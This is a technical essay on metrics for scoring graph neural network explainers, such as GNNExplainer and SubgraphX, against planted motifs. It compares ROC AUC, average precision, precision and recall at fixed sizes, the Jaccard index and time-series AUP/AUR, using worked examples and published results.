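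Many papers make the broader claim that the precision-recall area is better than ROC AUC for imbalanced data. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made it. Of these, 167 gave no source, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. The most frequently cited source was Davis and Goadrich, who compared the two curves but never said that one area should replace the other. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to metrics, still warns that ROC AUC can be misleading under severe imbalance because the false positive rate has all the negatives in its denominator.

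### Both areas use only the ranking

ROC AUC and average precision both depend only on the order of the edges. Squaring or halving every importance score leaves that order unchanged, so neither measure changes.

Suppose one explainer scores the six motif edges 0.51 and the other 94 edges 0.50, while a second scores the motif edges 0.99 and the others 0.01. The second mask separates the motif from its surroundings much more sharply, but both explainers have a ROC AUC of 1 and an average precision of 1. Both metrics depend only on how the edges are ranked, so switching between them doesn't help a researcher who objects to rank-only scores.

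Image benchmarks offer a score that does use magnitudes. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, generated 10,000 pictures of simple 3D shapes and tested explainers on a model that answers questions about them, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The reference explanation for that question is the set of pixels that show the sphere. Their relevance mass accuracy is

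mass accuracy = sum of importance scores inside the reference explanation / sum of all importance scores

In the example above, the first explainer gets 3.06/50.06, or 0.06, and the second gets 5.94/6.88, or 0.86. This value is the probability that an edge picked at random, with chances proportional to the importance scores, belongs to the motif. It is closer than either area to what Himmelhuber and colleagues said they wanted.

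The drawback is that mass accuracy depends on the scale of the scores. An explainer that gives motif edges 0.8 and other edges 0.2 has a mass accuracy of 0.20, and squaring its scores raises that to 0.51 without changing the ranking. Arras and colleagues faced this kind of choice when they combined each pixel's three colour values into one positive number. They tried ten ways and reported the best result for each explainer and score. They also paired mass accuracy with a second measure that uses only the order of the pixels.

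For graph explainers, the scale of the scores may reflect the training set-up. GNNExplainer penalises the sum of its mask values, so a stronger penalty could push the wrong edges closer to zero and raise mass accuracy without moving any motif edge up the ranking. That may help a user who looks at the raw mask, but it makes no difference to one who sees only the six highest-scoring edges.

Precision at a stated cut-off also addresses the original complaint, since it gives the share of selected edges that belong to the motif. Average precision averages this share over several cut-offs, which depend on where the motif edges rank, so it generally doesn't equal the precision of any single explanation a user sees.

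### Extra negatives can have opposite effects

Adding true negatives does lower the false positive rate if the number of false positives stays the same. But a larger neighbourhood also contains more edges that an explainer can wrongly rank above the motif, so false positives may grow in proportion and leave the rate unchanged.

Explainers A and B from the worked example show both possibilities. In the first, the neighbourhood gains 900 edges, which both explainers rank last. In the second, ten edges replace each of the 94 wrong edges at the same place in the ranking, as in the 946-edge example above.

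| Neighbourhood | Base rate | ROC AUC, A and B | Average precision, A | Average precision, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 100 edges | 6% | 0.913 | 0.286 | 0.852 |
| 900 more edges, all ranked last | 0.6% | 0.992 | 0.286 | 0.852 |
| Ten copies of every wrong edge | 0.6% | 0.913 | 0.039 | 0.835 |

The two larger neighbourhoods have the same base rate, but in one ROC AUC rises while average precision does not change, and in the other ROC AUC does not change while average precision falls. A rare positive class therefore raises ROC AUC only if the extra negatives are easy to rank below the positives.

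Easy negatives are a practical problem when researchers score explanations of node predictions. A three-layer GNN cannot use edges more than three hops from the node, so an explainer should score them zero. If an evaluation script counts every edge in the graph, instead of only those within three hops, it adds many of these easy negatives. ROC AUC then rises even though the explanations are the same. Average precision does not change, provided that the explainer scores every motif edge above zero.

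The extra edges also bring scores closer together. An explainer with a ROC AUC of 0.85 on the original neighbourhood would score 0.986 with the 900 edges added, against 0.992 for A, so the difference between them shrinks from 0.063 to 0.006. The ranking stays the same, but a reader could easily take the two for equals. To this extent Himmelhuber and colleagues are right, and a paper that reports ROC AUC should state which edges it counted.

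The ten-copies case better represents a dense network, where many of the new edges resemble those the explainer already ranks wrongly. A user reading down A's ranking now passes 40 wrong edges before the first right one, instead of four. Average precision reflects this increase, but ROC AUC does not. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) also notes that ROC AUC uses rates, so it doesn't show the absolute number of errors.

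### Too high compared with what?

Calling a score too optimistic requires something to compare it with. Himmelhuber and colleagues compared ROC AUC with PR AUC, but the two have different scales. Random ranking gives a ROC AUC of 0.5 and, with six motif edges among 100, a PR AUC of about 0.10. A ROC AUC of 0.98 and a PR AUC of 0.51 are therefore both far above chance, and the difference between them doesn't show which measure is the better guide.

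The same ranking can have a high ROC AUC and a much lower average precision. Suppose a neighbourhood has 156 edges, and an explainer ranks three wrong edges first, followed by the six edges of the house motif. Each house edge then outranks 147 of the 150 wrong edges, so ROC AUC is 0.98. Average precision is only 0.50 because the three mistakes are at the top. Three of the first six edges belong to the house, so recall at six edges is also 0.50. These values are close to the averages for shoulder nodes, including the recall of 0.51 that Himmelhuber and colleagues measured after cutting each explanation to six edges. Real rankings will vary from node to node, but a ranking like this is enough to produce the largest gap in their table.

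A ROC AUC of 0.98 does not mean that 98% of the explanation is right, and a clearer caption could prevent that misreading. McDermott and colleagues accept that a high ROC AUC can communicate performance poorly, but they argue that the level of a single score is irrelevant when the aim is to choose between models. For that purpose, the score needs to rise when a model improves in the ways that matter. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reach a similar view from simulations and a real case, and argue that the usual objection misinterprets the difference between ROC and precision-recall plots.

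ROC AUC can even appear to understate a model's performance. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) divides average precision by the base rate to get an enrichment ratio. When positives are rare, this ratio can be high even though ROC AUC is moderate, because a model may rank a few positives near the top and the rest much lower. The ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the base rate, so even a perfect explainer scores only 2 at a base rate of 50%.

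### Evidence of a change in order

A case where ROC AUC ranks the worse explainer first would be stronger evidence against it. The table from Himmelhuber and colleagues has no such case, because GNNExplainer is the only explainer in it. Shoulder nodes do tie for first on ROC AUC and come last on PR AUC, but nobody has to choose between explaining shoulder nodes and explaining cycle nodes. Their neighbourhoods also have different base rates, so the PR AUCs are not strictly comparable.

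Saito and Rehmsmeier compared five programs that look for the genes for microRNAs, small molecules that help regulate other genes. One test set had 819 positives and 11,060 negatives, a base rate of 6.9%. The other had 111 positives and 13,444 negatives, a base rate of 0.8%.

| Program | First set, ROC AUC | First set, PR area | Second set, ROC AUC | Second set, PR area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiRFinder | 0.992 (1st) | 0.945 (2nd) | 0.772 (2nd) | 0.106 (1st) |
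| miPred | 0.991 (2nd) | 0.976 (1st) | 0.707 (4th) | 0.024 (4th) |
| ProMiR | 0.974 (3rd) | 0.801 (3rd) | 0.711 (3rd) | 0.035 (3rd) |
| RNAfold | 0.964 (4th) | 0.670 (4th) | 0.706 (5th) | 0.015 (5th) |
| RNAmicro | 0.858 (5th) | 0.559 (5th) | 0.886 (1st) | 0.054 (2nd) |

In each set, the same tools come third, fourth and fifth on both measures, but different tools come first. In the first set, the ROC AUCs of the top two differ by only 0.001, which Saito and Rehmsmeier consider too small to matter. The disagreement is more serious in the second set, where RNAmicro leads clearly on ROC AUC but MiRFinder has about twice RNAmicro's precision-recall area, because it finds more of the genes at low false positive rates. MiRFinder's area of 0.106 is low, but it is about 13 times the base rate.

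Which program is better depends on what a biologist does with the list. MiRFinder is the obvious choice for someone with money to check a few dozen candidates. RNAmicro may be better for someone who wants to miss as few genes as possible and can work with a long list. The reversal shows that the choice of measure matters, but it does not by itself show that the ROC AUC ranking is wrong. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) also reports that the ranking of methods for finding circuits inside neural networks changes between ROC AUC and precision at a fixed size.

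### How the two areas weigh mistakes

Two theorems by McDermott and colleagues identify where such disagreements come from. The first gave the loss for each motif edge in the worked example, and it can also be written with rates instead of counts. Take each motif edge in turn and set the cut-off at its score, t. Let FPR(t) be the false positive rate at that cut-off, S(t) the share of all edges that the explainer selects there, and π the base rate. Then

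ROC AUC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

PR area = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / S(t)]

Both averages run over the motif edges. In a short list, the second formula gives average precision only if S(t) includes the motif edge itself.

The factor 1 − π is the same for every explainer on a given graph, so it cannot change their order, but dividing by S(t) can. S(t) is small near the top of the ranking, so a false positive there lowers the precision-recall area more than one further down. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two areas should depend on which mistakes matter to the user, not on class imbalance.

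That conclusion is mostly right, but the base rate also affects precision through the selected share, which equals π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR. When motif edges are rare, wrong edges can make up nearly all of the selection at a false positive rate that would barely lower precision in a balanced dataset. The next table gives the precision of an explainer that has found half the motif.

| False positive rate | Base rate 50% | Base rate 6% | Base rate 0.6% |
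|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.03 |

At a base rate of 0.6%, most of the loss in average precision comes from the highest-ranked 1% of wrong edges. Lowering an explainer's false positive rate from 10% to 5% halves its false positives but raises its precision only from 0.03 to 0.06. Rarity therefore shortens the part of the ranking that strongly affects average precision. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a paper on a heart condition, describes this as greater sensitivity rather than a ceiling, because a perfect ranking scores 1 at any base rate. It uses average precision to select models and also reports ROC AUC.

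Precision-recall area emphasizes the top of the ranking even when the classes are balanced. In the simulation by Saito and Rehmsmeier, two of the classifiers have a ROC AUC of 0.8, but one has more positives near the top of its ranking. I calculated their precision-recall areas from the distributions that generated the scores. When positives and negatives are equally common, the classifier with more positives near the top has an area of 0.84, compared with 0.74 for the other. With ten negatives for every positive, the gap widens, with areas of 0.51 and 0.23.

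The second theorem concerns the smallest improvement to a ranking, which is swapping a motif edge with the wrong edge directly above it. Every such swap adds the same amount to ROC AUC, but according to the theorem, a swap higher in the ranking always adds more to the area under the precision-recall curve. Consistent with this, swapping Explainer A's first motif edge raised average precision about three times as much as swapping its last.

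For average precision the rule about higher swaps has exceptions in short lists. When an explainer moves a motif edge up one place from rank r, the gain is

gain in average precision = precision at rank r / [number of motif edges × (r − 1)]

Moving a motif edge up one place, past a wrong edge, usually adds more to average precision near the top of the ranking, because of the division by r − 1. But precision can rise further down the ranking, sometimes fast enough to outweigh that division. Suppose the first two of six motif edges are at ranks 10 and 12. Moving the edge at rank 10 up one place adds 0.0019 to average precision, while moving the edge at rank 12 up one place adds 0.0025. This happens when motif edges sit close together below a run of wrong ones. For ROC AUC, every such swap adds the same amount, wherever it occurs in the ranking.

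### People read explanations from the top

McDermott and colleagues recommend ROC AUC when nobody knows how a model will be used, because there is then no reason to prioritize fixing one of its mistakes over another. They also recommend it where misses are especially harmful, as in cancer screening, and where groups with different base rates need equal treatment. They reserve the precision-recall area for cases where false positives are worse than misses and fairness between groups is not a concern. Their example is a search for new drugs in which only the most promising molecules go on to expensive laboratory tests.

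Explanations usually resemble the drug search, because the user of a soft mask rarely looks at all 100 edges. GNNExplainer outputs a small subgraph of the highest-scoring edges, so the user sees the same subgraph whether a wrong edge ranks 40th or 90th. With room for six edges, B shows five edges of the house and A shows one. Average precision reflects this difference by rating B far higher, while ROC AUC rates the two explainers as equal.

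When users start at the top of the ranking and stop early, as they do with many explainers, there is good reason to prefer average precision. This reason doesn't depend on the share of true negatives and would apply just as well if the motif made up half the neighbourhood. Rarity matters indirectly, because a small motif means a small explanation, and most of the comparisons that go into ROC AUC then involve edges that no user will look at.

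Other users need the whole motif. A chemist who wants to remove the toxic part of a molecule has to know all of it, and an engineer checking a model for a forbidden shortcut may prefer ten false alarms to one miss. If they inspect the top 20 edges, they find the complete house with A but miss one edge with B, and they would have to inspect 55 of B's edges to find it. A is better for this purpose, but its average precision is only a third of B's.

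ROC AUC does not put A first either. McDermott and colleagues say that when misses are harmful, a measure should give more credit for repairs low in the ranking, but ROC AUC gives equal credit everywhere. Recall after 20 edges directly measures what the chemist needs. It is 6/6 for A and 5/6 for B.

Average precision can also be too sensitive to order for users who look at the top-ranked edges. Suppose an explainer ranks one wrong edge first and the six motif edges immediately after it. Its average precision is 0.73. If the wrong edge were sixth, with five motif edges before it and one after, average precision would be 0.98. Someone who sees the first seven edges as a drawing sees the same subgraph both times, with precision 6/7 and recall 1.

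## Precision and recall of an explanation cut to a fixed size

Users of an explainer usually see only a finished subgraph. Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) say in *Graph Neural Networks Including Sparse Interpretability* that this subgraph should be small because people have to be able to read it and because acting on it costs money. Any score for the subgraph depends on the cut-off used to produce it.

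### Counting hits among the top k edges

The simplest cut-off is a number of edges, k. If the reference explanation has m edges and h of them are among the k highest-scoring edges, then

- Precision at k = h / k
- Recall at k = h / m

When k equals m, precision and recall are equal. Each wrong edge in the selection takes the place of one motif edge, so there are as many false positives as false negatives.

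At any other size, precision at k is recall at k multiplied by m/k. At a given k, that factor is the same for every explainer tested on the same graph, so precision and recall rank the explainers in the same order. Changing k can change the order, as it does for Explainers A and B from the worked example.

| Edges kept | Hits, A | Recall, A | Precision, A | Hits, B | Recall, B | Precision, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
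| 6 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| 55 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.11 |

B scores much higher than A at six edges, the two tie at 15, and A scores higher from 20 edges until B's last motif edge is included at 55.

The number of edges kept, k, limits precision and recall. If the ground truth has m edges, recall cannot exceed k/m when k is less than m, and precision cannot exceed m/k when k is greater than m. A random selection has an average recall of k divided by the number of edges in the neighbourhood, so keeping 20 of 100 edges at random gives an average recall of 0.20.

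These limits can reveal mistakes in published tables. In *Edge-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks by Extending Explainability Methods*, Kasanishi, Wang and Yamasaki (2021) tested explainers on BA-Shapes and defined recall as the percentage of the correct edges that appear in the top five. A house has six edges, so recall cannot exceed 5/6, or 0.83, but they report 0.91 for one explainer and 0.87 for their own run of GNNExplainer. They most likely divided by the five selected edges, which gives precision. Their table also includes the 0.93 that Ying and colleagues reported for GNNExplainer, which is probably a ROC AUC and so not comparable with precision or recall.

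### Does recall account for sparsity?

Himmelhuber and colleagues wanted to score the finished subgraph as well as the ranking, partly to compare soft masks with hard ones. They chose recall "to account for the sparsity of an explanation".

Recall alone does not reward compact explanations, because adding an edge never lowers it. An explainer that returned the whole neighbourhood would score 1. If the number of edges is fixed in advance, that limit, rather than recall, keeps the explanation sparse.

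Himmelhuber and colleagues' results for GNNExplainer show the effect. The last column adds the precision calculated from their recall at 20 edges, given that each motif has six edges.

| Node explained | Recall, 6 edges | Recall, 20 edges | Precision, 20 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of house | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Shoulder of house | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Bottom of house | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
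| Cycle | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.29 |

Recall rises in every row, even though the explanations are more than three times as large and at least 70% of their edges are wrong. Himmelhuber and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between compactness and completeness, but their recall figures show only the gain in completeness.

Part of the gain is also due to chance. Cycle nodes improve most, from 0.52 to 0.97, but by the earlier estimate their neighbourhoods have only about 50 edges. Picking 20 at random would give a recall of 0.40, compared with 0.20 in a BA-Shapes neighbourhood of 100 edges.

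Their written definition describes false negatives as edges that are in the explainer's subgraph but not in the reference explanation. Those edges are false positives, and putting them into the formula for recall gives precision. This would explain why they expected the score to reflect compactness, since precision, unlike recall, falls when an explainer adds wrong edges.

But the numbers in Himmelhuber and colleagues' table are ordinary recall, not precision. With 20 edges kept and only six in the motif, precision could not exceed 0.30, and the table has values up to 0.98. The six-edge column does not show which measure was used, because precision and recall are equal when the explanation has as many edges as the motif.

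### Scores that count both kinds of error

Three common scores get worse when an explanation includes a wrong edge and also when it misses a right one:

- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)
- Jaccard index = TP / (TP + FP + FN)
- Structural Hamming distance = FP + FN

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The Jaccard index, or intersection over union, is the number of edges that the explanation and the reference share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Structural Hamming distance is the number of edge additions and deletions needed to turn the explanation into the reference, so lower is better.

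The eight-edge explanation in the first confusion matrix has four true positives, four false positives and two false negatives. Its F1 is 8/14, or 0.57, its Jaccard index is 4/10, or 0.40, and its structural Hamming distance is 6.

The Jaccard index equals F1 / (2 − F1), so both measures always rank two explanations of the same prediction in the same order. The rankings can differ after averaging over many predictions, because the Jaccard index is lower than F1 for partial matches. Two explanations with F1 scores of 1 and 0 average 0.5 on both measures. Two explanations that each have an F1 score of 0.55 average higher on F1 (0.55) but lower on the Jaccard index (0.38).

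Structural Hamming distance counts the edges an explanation gets wrong, so it has the same weakness as plain accuracy. An empty explanation of a house has a distance of 6, the same as the eight-edge explanation that contains most of the house. For Explainer A, every cut-off that keeps at least one edge gives a distance above 6, so choosing the cut-off with the lowest distance would produce an empty explanation.

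The other two scores penalize an empty explanation more heavily. GraphXAI, a software library for testing graph explainers, uses the Jaccard index. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) introduced the library in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*. Because a prediction can have several valid explanations, they compute the Jaccard index against each valid reference and keep the highest value. In MUTAG, for example, they accept a carbon ring with either an NH2 or an NO2 group.

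When k and m are known, the number of hits, h, determines every score in this section, so counting both kinds of error adds little. In *B-cos GNNs*, Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026) use the Jaccard index on the top-scoring nodes as their main measure, with k equal to m, the number of nodes in the reference. They point out that it penalises both false positives and false negatives, but the two counts are always equal when k = m. The index is then h / (2m − h), which ranks the explanations of any one graph in the same order as recall.

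The results of Groß and colleagues show that a score at fixed size can rank methods differently from ROC AUC. On BA-2motifs, GNNExplainer has a Jaccard index of 0.57 and a ROC AUC of 0.82. Integrated Gradients, which attributes a prediction by adding up gradients between a blank input and the real one, has 0.54 and 0.89. However, the Jaccard indices differ by only 0.03 and have standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.12 over five runs, so the difference in ranking could be noise. Their proposed model comes first on both measures on all three datasets.

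### Where the number of edges comes from

Researchers often set k to the size of the planted motif. Himmelhuber and colleagues object that this leaks information about the right answer into the test, because a user with a real graph would not know how many edges to keep. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022) make a similar complaint in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* and consider the choice of cut-off a fundamental problem for anyone who wants to act on an explanation.

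Setting k to the true number of edges leaks information that can raise the score, because the test then leaves out any error from guessing that number wrong. If an explainer ranks all six house edges first, its explanation is perfect when cut to six edges. A user who didn't know the true number and kept ten edges would get a precision of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.75, and one who kept three would get a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67.

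The leak matters less when researchers only compare soft masks with one another, since every explainer receives the same k. It still makes the scores higher than a user should expect, and it gives soft masks an advantage over hard masks whose size the explainer must determine.

Lin and colleagues' evaluation has a variant of the leak. They lower the score threshold until the subgraph has at least as many nodes as the motif, then report only precision. Four of a house motif's six edges are enough to connect its five nodes, so an explainer could miss the other two and still have a precision of 1.

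*Evaluating Link Prediction Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Borile, Perotti and Panisson, 2023) describes two ways to set a cut-off. One is a standard value, 0.5 for GNNExplainer and 0 for explainers that can give negative scores. The other is the best threshold on the ROC curve, which leaks more of the ground truth than using the motif's size does, because finding it requires knowing which edges are correct. The paper then reports specificity and sensitivity (recall).

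A common way to pick the best point on an ROC curve is to maximise recall minus the false positive rate. This would cut A at 20 edges, where its recall is 1.00 and its false positive rate is 0.15, and B at five edges, where the values are 0.83 and 0. A scores slightly higher, 0.85 against 0.83, even though 14 of its 20 edges are wrong and all five of B's are right.

#### Choosing the size by search

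Himmelhuber and colleagues recommend choosing the cut-off by grid search on a test set, trying a range of values and keeping the best. The search would have to use different graphs from the final scoring, or the cut-off would again be chosen using the answers it is scored against.

They do not say which quantity the search should maximise, and the remedy depends on that choice. A search for the highest recall would keep every edge. A search for the highest F1 would cut A at 15 edges (F1 of 0.48) and B at five (F1 of 0.91). Each explainer then gets a size that suits its own ranking, which is fairer than cutting both at six edges.

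But the search still needs reference explanations for the graphs it runs on. Every house in BA-Shapes has six edges, so an explainer that ranks those edges well will score best with a cut-off near six, and that number will carry over to the test houses. The cut-off is therefore still based on the motif's size, even though the search no longer uses the reference explanations for the test graphs.

This is a fair test only for a user who has some labelled examples of the same kind. A harder test would choose the cut-off on one motif and apply it to another. For example, a cut-off of six edges suits the rings in Tree-Cycles but would limit recall to 0.50 on the three-by-three grids in Tree-Grid, which have 12 edges.

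Azzolin and colleagues used both kinds of cut-off. For their molecule data, they chose the threshold with the best F1 against the reference, including molecules that lack the motif. For two other datasets, they used a rule that doesn't require a reference. They sorted the scores from high to low and cut at the first one that differed from the score before it by at least 40%. This rule lets the size vary from one graph to the next, but it relies on a clear gap in the scores, and rescaling them can move the gap.

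Another option is to cut every explanation to a size chosen without reference to the motif. Agarwal and colleagues keep the top 25% of nodes, edges or features. In a neighbourhood of 100 edges, this keeps 25, so even a perfect ranking of a six-edge house motif has a precision and a Jaccard index of only 0.24. In a 31-bond molecule, it keeps about eight bonds, and a perfect ranking of the nine-bond nitrobenzene motif has a Jaccard index of 0.89. This difference comes entirely from the sizes of the motif and the neighbourhood or molecule, so results at a fixed percentage should be reported with the highest achievable score.

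Scoring an explanation at several sizes is better than scoring it at one when nobody knows how many edges users will want. *GInX-Eval* (2023) keeps the highest-scoring edges at a range of fractions, and *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* uses ten sizes. For A and B, two sizes would be enough to show that their order reverses.

A paper should also state what it does with edges that are disconnected from the rest of the explanation. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) cuts the masks of GNNExplainer and PGExplainer to a fixed number of edges, and warns that the remaining edges may not form a connected subgraph. GNNExplainer's original procedure discards any piece not connected to the node being explained. If the one wrong edge in B's top six were such a piece, discarding it would raise precision from 0.83 to 1, but the explanation would then have only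 five edges.

### Areas under separate precision and recall curves

Researchers who explain predictions from time series often average over many cut-offs instead of choosing one. Each part of the input is a single measurement, such as a patient's heart rate at a given hour. The area under the precision curve (AUP) averages precision over the cut-offs, and the area under the recall curve (AUR) averages recall.

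Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, built artificial time series in which they knew which measurements were informative. They ranked the measurements by importance score and kept the highest until these made up a set share of the total score, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They argue that keeping a fixed number of measurements would be misleading, because scores fall off steeply and measurements next to each other in the ranking may have very different scores.

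They also weight each measurement by its score:

- Weighted precision = total score of the selected informative measurements / total score of all selected measurements
- Weighted recall = total score of the selected informative measurements / total score of all informative measurements

AUP and AUR are the areas under the precision and recall curves as the share kept goes from 0% to 100%. Keeping the two scores separate helped Ismail and colleagues diagnose a fault in the explainers, which highlighted nearly every feature at an informative time step. This made AUR very high and AUP very low for identifying features.

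However, the weighting is flawed because it doesn't penalize an explanation for missing an informative measurement with a score of zero, which adds nothing to either total in weighted recall. Likewise, if an explainer gave five of a house motif's six edges a score of 1 and the sixth a score of 0, weighted recall would reach 1 once those five were selected, while ordinary recall would be 0.83.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, kept the names AUP and AUR but changed the calculation. They use ordinary, unweighted precision and recall, and move a score threshold, τ, from 0 to 1:

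AUP = area under precision(τ), and AUR = area under recall(τ)

This version of AUR is the average importance score of the informative measurements, because each one counts as selected at every threshold up to its own score and so contributes that score to the area. The scores of the other measurements do not affect AUR.

Suppose an explainer gives a score of 1 to one house edge, 0.5 to the other five, and 0 to every edge outside the house. Its AUR is 3.5/6, or 0.58. Squaring the scores lowers it to 0.38, and taking square roots raises it to 0.76. ROC AUC and average precision are 1 in all three cases, because every house edge still ranks above every other edge.

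The dependence on scale affects the main comparison in the paper. Crabbé and van der Schaar introduce Dynamask, an explainer that pushes scores towards 0 or 1. They compare it with explainers whose scores have no fixed range, so they rescale those scores using the lowest and highest values. In one experiment, the model sums the squares of a few informative measurements. All the explainers have an AUP of at least 0.99, but Dynamask has an AUR of 0.58 and the other four have between 0.14 and 0.16.

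The four explainers with low AUR may have attributed the output almost perfectly, although Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that Dynamask identifies a much larger portion of the informative measurements. Each informative measurement contributes its own square to the model's output, so an ideal explainer could return exactly those squares. With 130 informative measurements whose values are roughly normal, the largest square is typically seven or eight times the average. After rescaling to a maximum of 1, even these ideal scores would average only about 0.13 or 0.14.

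A second experiment, with a trained model, gives a similar result. Dynamask has a much higher AUP than Integrated Gradients (0.88 against 0.56), but the gap is smaller on ROC AUC (0.93 against 0.91) and PR AUC (0.85 against 0.79). Integrated Gradients gives 87% of the measurements a rescaled score above 0.5, though only a third are informative. Its ranking is nearly as good as Dynamask's, and a higher threshold would remove many of the false positives.

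AUP and AUR are useful if people will read the attribution scores themselves and expect 0.5 to mean the same thing for every explainer, but they are poor for comparing explainers whose users will look only at the top of the ranking. A paper that reports them needs to specify which version it used, how it rescaled the attribution scores, and what precision it assigned to thresholds that select nothing.

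### What papers report in 2026

Recent papers use different scores. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) still relies mainly on ROC AUC. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026), which proposes a common framework, defines accuracy as the Jaccard index. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) also uses the Jaccard index and notes that it requires a threshold that earlier work leaves unspecified. For time series, *TimeSAE* (2026) reports AUP, AUR and the area under the precision-recall curve.

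Some papers report a score for the ranking alongside scores for the finished explanation. *NICE* (2026) reports average gains of 6.42% in F1, 8.67% in recall and 7.57% in ROC AUC over the strongest competing explainer. It cites the gains in recall and ROC AUC as evidence that the improvement doesn't depend on a favourable threshold. Only the ROC AUC gain supports that claim, because recall, like F1, changes with the threshold.

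*Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) uses hit rates, which are easier to read but less demanding. Its top-1 hit rate is the share of graphs in which the highest-scoring node is correct, and its top-5 hit rate is the share with at least one correct node among the first five. Applied to edges, the top-5 hit rate would give both A and B a perfect score, although A has one house edge in its top five and B has five. Five edges picked at random from the 100-edge neighbourhood would include at least one house edge 27% of the time.

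## Comparing importance scores with methods that return a subgraph

ROC AUC and average precision need a ranking, but Zorro and SubgraphX return hard masks, which don't provide one. This makes the two methods hard to compare with GNNExplainer or PGExplainer by ROC AUC.

### How Zorro and SubgraphX choose their explanations

Zorro adds nodes and node features one at a time until randomizing the rest of the input rarely changes the prediction. It first tests every candidate individually, but at each later step it tests only the ten most promising remaining nodes and the ten most promising remaining features. Funke and colleagues used 100 sets of random values for each test. The user chooses how reliably the explanation must preserve the prediction before the search stops, but not how many nodes the explanation contains.

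SubgraphX instead prunes the graph, removing one node at a time until the rest fits within the size limit. Yuan and colleagues ran 20 of these passes for each explanation. If a removal splits the graph, SubgraphX keeps only the largest piece. At each step it considers 12 nodes for removal, either those with the fewest connections or those with the most. It favours removals that led to high-scoring subgraphs in earlier passes, but gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried.

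To estimate a subgraph's Shapley value, SubgraphX draws 100 random sets of the nodes around it and runs the model on each set with and without the subgraph, setting the features of all absent nodes to zero. SubgraphX returns the highest-scoring subgraph that any of its search passes ended on, and it does not score individual edges.

### One point instead of a curve

A hard mask has one confusion matrix, so it has one recall, one precision and one false positive rate. The ROC plots in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) show each yes-or-no classifier as a single cross. The two ends of an ROC curve, where an explainer selects nothing or everything, are the same for every explainer and so give no information about its quality.

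Bajaj, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks*, left SubgraphX and PGM-Explainer, which returns a set of nodes, out of an AUC comparison because neither method scores edges. The comparison measured how much an explanation changes when the graph contains noise. They explained a graph, altered some of its edges and node features without changing the prediction, and explained it again. They took the eight highest-scoring edges of the first explanation as the reference and used ROC AUC to measure how well the second explanation ranked those edges above the others.

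Leaving a method out of a comparison can change which explainer appears best. In a separate test on planted motifs, Bajaj and colleagues report both ROC AUC and accuracy. On BA-Community, their own method, RCExplainer, has the highest ROC AUC, at 0.995. PGM-Explainer has the highest accuracy, at 0.926 against 0.916 for RCExplainer, but they list its ROC AUC as "n.a.".

Some explainers that return a subgraph calculate edge scores in the process. RCExplainer keeps the edges it gives a probability above 0.5, and Bajaj and colleagues used those probabilities to compute ROC AUC. Where such scores exist, ranking the edges by them solves the problem.

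### Forcing a curve through the point

An evaluation script will still return a ROC AUC for a hard mask if it receives a score of 1 for every selected edge and 0 for every other edge. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) describes the usual practice of joining ROC points with straight lines. For a hard mask, the lines run from the bottom left corner to the mask's point and on to the top right corner. The area below them is

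ROC AUC = (1 + recall − false positive rate) / 2

Suppose a hard method returns the top six edges of Explainer B from the worked example, five of them in the house and one outside it. Recall is 5/6 and the false positive rate is 1/94, so ROC AUC is 0.911. Average precision is computed from only two cut-offs. At six edges, recall rises to 5/6 with a precision of 5/6, which contributes 0.694. At 100 edges, recall rises by the remaining 1/6 with a precision of 0.06, which contributes 0.010 and brings average precision to 0.704.

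B's full ranking has a ROC AUC of 0.913 and an average precision of 0.852. A user who looks at six edges sees the same subgraph with the ranking or the hard mask, so the hard mask's lower scores come entirely from the missing order. Most of the drop in average precision, 0.139 of 0.147, comes from losing the order among the six selected edges. B ranks its one wrong edge last of the six, which the hard mask cannot show.

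Cutting B's ranking hardly changes its ROC AUC because its missed edge, at rank 55, happens to be close to halfway down the unselected edges. When straight lines join the ROC points, the area under them counts each tied pair as half right, a result that *Machine Learning Classifiers Do Not Improve the Prediction of Academic Risk* (2018) credits to Bamber (1975). The hard mask ties a missed motif edge with every other unselected edge, so the edge counts as if it ranked halfway down that group. Cutting Explainer A has quite different effects.

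| Hard mask | ROC AUC | ROC AUC of full ranking | Average precision | Average precision of full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's top 6 edges | 0.911 | 0.913 | 0.704 | 0.852 |
| A's top 6 edges | 0.557 | 0.913 | 0.078 | 0.286 |
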